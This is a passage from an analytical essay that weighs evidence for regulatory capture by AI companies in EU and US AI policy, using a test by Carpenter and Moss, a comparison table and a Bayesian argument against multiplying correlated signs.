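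The Plan omitted three other common requests: guidance on copyright, a national privacy law and safeguards for high-risk uses. Even organisations that shared the government's enthusiasm for rapid development saw some need for safeguards. Nearly all of the more than 9,000 individuals who wrote in were worried about copyright. The Plan gave neither them nor the developers what they wanted on copyright, although Trump sided with the developers in his speech that day.

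The Plan also contained things that few organisations had asked for. Only a handful cared about "woke AI", but the government made it a priority and issued an order on it the same day. Developers that want to sell models to federal agencies now have the extra burden of satisfying the government about ideological bias. A captured government might do this to please its voters, but officials who were simply following the industry's instructions would be unlikely to.

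*Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) also compares the submissions with the Plan. According to an automatically generated summary by PulseAugur, the study suggests that the Plan mainly reflects private-sector priorities and gives less space to individuals' worries about daily life. Comparing topics can show whose subjects the government took up, but not whose position it adopted, because two comments about state laws may ask for opposite things.

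This government is not the only one to ignore individuals. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) studied a February 2024 American consultation on open AI models, held under Biden, along with consultations in Australia and Colombia. The American consultation drew 326 comments, about three-quarters of them from individuals. Officials in all three countries seemed unresponsive to the feedback. If governments with different policies all ignore individual comments, doing so is a poor sign of capture by AI companies.

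The bigger problem is that the government had already announced what it wanted when it requested comments. NITRD explains that the Plan was meant to keep burdensome requirements from hampering private companies. Washington Technology's *Inside industry's wishlist for a new national AI strategy* (2025) found that many respondents aligned their submissions with the administration's views, and quotes OpenAI as saying it agreed with Trump about the prosperity and freedom AI would bring. The requests therefore probably resemble the Plan partly because companies were following the government.

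In a better study, researchers would look for narrow requests that only companies made and check how many succeeded. They could do this fairly quickly because IFP has used AI to extract recommendations from all the submissions into a searchable database. They could also compare the wording of the comments with that of the Plan, since both are public.

The remaining signs depend mostly on private contacts. The White House doesn't publish a register of its officials' meetings with companies, and lobbying filings contain little about them. David Sacks, who kept AI investments while advising Trump, is the clearest career link between the industry and the administration. The December order required the new task force to consult him about which state laws to challenge, so a man with a financial interest had a part in particular decisions. But Trump had favoured light regulation before he appointed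 Sacks.

### The signs side by side

The last column rates how strongly each observation supports the sign in its row. For example, strong evidence that companies lobbied is not strong evidence of capture.

| Sign | Observation | Best innocent explanation | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departure from the public interest, EU | Protection starts 12 to 16 months late, and some products escape it for longer | Duties without standards would have worked badly | Modest |
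| Departure from the public interest, US | Safety reporting ended, and the government threatened state laws | Voters chose a president who promised fewer rules | Weak for the repeal, moderate for the December order |
| Intent and action, EU | Trade bodies campaigned for a delay from early 2025 | They thought the timetable was unworkable | Strong |
| Intent and action, US | Developers asked for light rules and an override of state laws | The government had invited requests | Strong |
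| Responsiveness, EU | Lawmakers granted a delay but refused a full pause and kept registration | They judged each request on its merits | Modest |
| Responsiveness, US | The Plan suited developers and left out safeguards | The government set its aims before reading the comments | Weak |
| Revolving door, EU | A former Meta employee led work on a related law | She did not lead work on the AI proposal | Very weak |
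| Revolving door, US | An adviser with AI investments had a say in which state laws to challenge | Trump chose someone who already agreed with him | Moderate |
| Drafting provenance, EU | The proposal tied the delay to standards, as trade bodies had asked | It was the obvious remedy | Weak |
| Drafting provenance, US | Requests and Plan share themes, with no documented copying | Companies echoed the government | Very weak |
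| Information and outlook, EU | Officials cited companies' experience and skipped an impact assessment | Companies know their costs, and the Commission was in a hurry | Modest |
| Information and outlook, US | Officials treated regulation mainly as an obstacle | They believed this before taking office | Weak |

### Why the rows cannot be multiplied

It is tempting to give each row a likelihood ratio and multiply them. That is correct only if, once we know whether capture occurred, one sign tells us nothing more about whether another will appear. Signs that come from the same campaign fail this condition. For two signs $A$ and $B$, the correct calculation is

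$$\frac{P(A, B \mid \text{capture})}{P(A, B \mid \text{no capture})} = \frac{P(A \mid \text{capture})}{P(A \mid \text{no capture})} \times \frac{P(B \mid A, \text{capture})}{P(B \mid A, \text{no capture})}$$

The second fraction measures how much $B$ adds once $A$ is known. If a trade body's campaign produced both, $B$ may add almost nothing.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies run a large campaign in every case of capture and in 60 per cent of other cases. A campaign usually leaves three signs: a published request, a series of meetings and a policy that resembles the request. Whether or not capture followed, each sign has a 90 per cent chance of appearing if there was a campaign and a 10 per cent chance if there was none. A given sign then has a probability of 0.9 with capture and $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.58$ without it, so it is about 1.55 times as likely with capture.

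An observer who multiplied three such ratios would get 3.7, and would raise a 20 per cent suspicion of capture to 48 per cent. The correct ratio for all three together is

$$\frac{0.9^3}{0.6 \times 0.9^3 + 0.4 \times 0.1^3} \approx 1.67$$

which raises it only to about 29 per cent. The first sign does nearly all the work. Twenty more of the same kind would add almost nothing, because together they could only prove that a campaign took place, and campaigns are common without capture. Their combined ratio can never exceed $1/0.6$, or about 1.67.

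Several pieces of the European evidence may come from the same lobbying campaign. DIGITALEUROPE's members include the largest technology companies, and several of them also submitted their own papers. If Google, Meta and two trade bodies all ask for a delay, an observer may be counting one campaign four times. The resemblance between their papers and the proposal is not independent of the campaign either.

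Signs of capture can also share an innocent cause. Trump's election explains why Sacks got his job, why companies praised the new administration and why the Plan favoured rapid development, so counting these as three separate signs would overstate the evidence for capture. Defenders of the Commission can make the same mistake by counting the missing standards, the haste and the skipped assessment as three separate excuses, when the missing standards may well have caused the other two.

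New evidence is most useful when it comes from a different process than the existing evidence. For example, an internal email in which a Commission official called the delay unnecessary would add much to the evidence in the lobby papers, because a lobbying campaign does not normally lead to such emails when there is no capture.

### Elections, agencies and repetition

Carpenter and Moss consider deregulation that voters have endorsed in an election less suspect than deregulation by an agency. The repeal of the 2023 order is a nearly perfect example of the kind voters have endorsed. Trump's party promised the repeal before he won the election, and he carried it out on his first day in office.

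The EU's postponement also came from elected politicians, since the directly elected Parliament and ministers from national governments both approved it. That makes it less suspect than if the EU's AI Office had quietly declined to enforce the duties. But voters had little chance to endorse the delay in advance. Parliament approved the original Act in March 2024, three months before the last European elections, so probably few candidates campaigned on delaying it.

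The December order has the weakest claim to voters' approval. The president was elected, but so were the senators who had rejected the moratorium and the state legislators whose laws he attacked. Carpenter and Moss note that officials under George W. Bush also used federal power over state law to deregulate. The review of the Federal Trade Commission's cases is even closer to the corrosive capture they describe, because it concerns how an agency enforces existing laws. In December 2025 the agency set aside an order against Rytr, whose AI tool could write fake customer reviews. Rytr is a small company, so this is poor evidence that the largest developers were behind the review of the agency's cases.

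Carpenter and Moss also require the diversion to be consistent or repeated. The EU's record is mixed. The law that postponed the high-risk duties also contained the ban on non-consensual sexual images. It gave the AI Office sole charge of many systems built on a general-purpose model from the same corporate group, with power to inspect companies' premises. A company may prefer one regulator to 27, so the change to the AI Office's role may not be purely a tightening. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes a wider review of the EU's digital laws as the next step, which could make the pattern clearer. If that review weakens the same duties again after the standards are ready, the Commission will no longer be able to cite missing standards, its best explanation for the first delay.

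In the United States, three major decisions in one year went the same way, which critics can fairly call repetition. But any government carrying out its programme makes a series of similar decisions, so repetition adds little evidence of capture unless the decisions continue after the original reason for them has gone. The government's 2026 restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI models also hurt two of the largest developers. This is hard to reconcile with control by the leading AI companies as a group. It is easier to reconcile with influence by some companies over others, but an accuser would have to name them.

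### Applying the three-part test

For the EU, the first part, a public-interest baseline, is in the law itself, which includes a promise not to reduce the level of protection. The second part is half met, because policy plainly moved toward what companies wanted, but a move away from the public interest is plausible but unproven. A critic can point out that people refused a job or a loan by a faulty system in 2027 will lack safeguards the EU had promised them, and that lawmakers rejected a version under which the duties could have started sooner. A defender can answer that rules nobody knows how to follow give people little protection in practice, and that fixed dates leave companies no reason to delay the standards.

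The trade body's own statements satisfy the tests for intent and action. The campaign's effect on the decision can't yet be observed, because late standards might have caused much the same delay without it. The best place to look for evidence would be internal Commission papers from July to November 2025, which the public has a right to request under EU law, with some exceptions.

The American decisions should be judged separately. On present evidence, the repeal of the 2023 order does not meet the test for capture. Whether or not the repeal was a mistake, it kept an election promise, and the government would very probably have done it without any lobbying in 2025. Critics can argue that donors helped shape the promise, which is possible, but that claim needs evidence from the 2024 campaign.

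The Action Plan meets the requirement of intent and action, since companies openly asked for much of what they got. Whether the Plan moved away from the public interest depends on how one weighs faster development against the missing safeguards. The companies' effect on the Plan cannot be observed, but the government's earlier statements suggest that they had little effect on its general direction. They could have had more effect on particular clauses.

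The December order comes closest to meeting the test. It went against a nearly unanimous Senate vote and advanced a policy that at least one leading developer had requested, and an adviser with AI investments helped carry it out. Its defenders can reasonably argue that a national market needs national rules, which Congress had failed to write. But there is no evidence that companies' requests changed the president's mind, or that he would have left the states alone without them.
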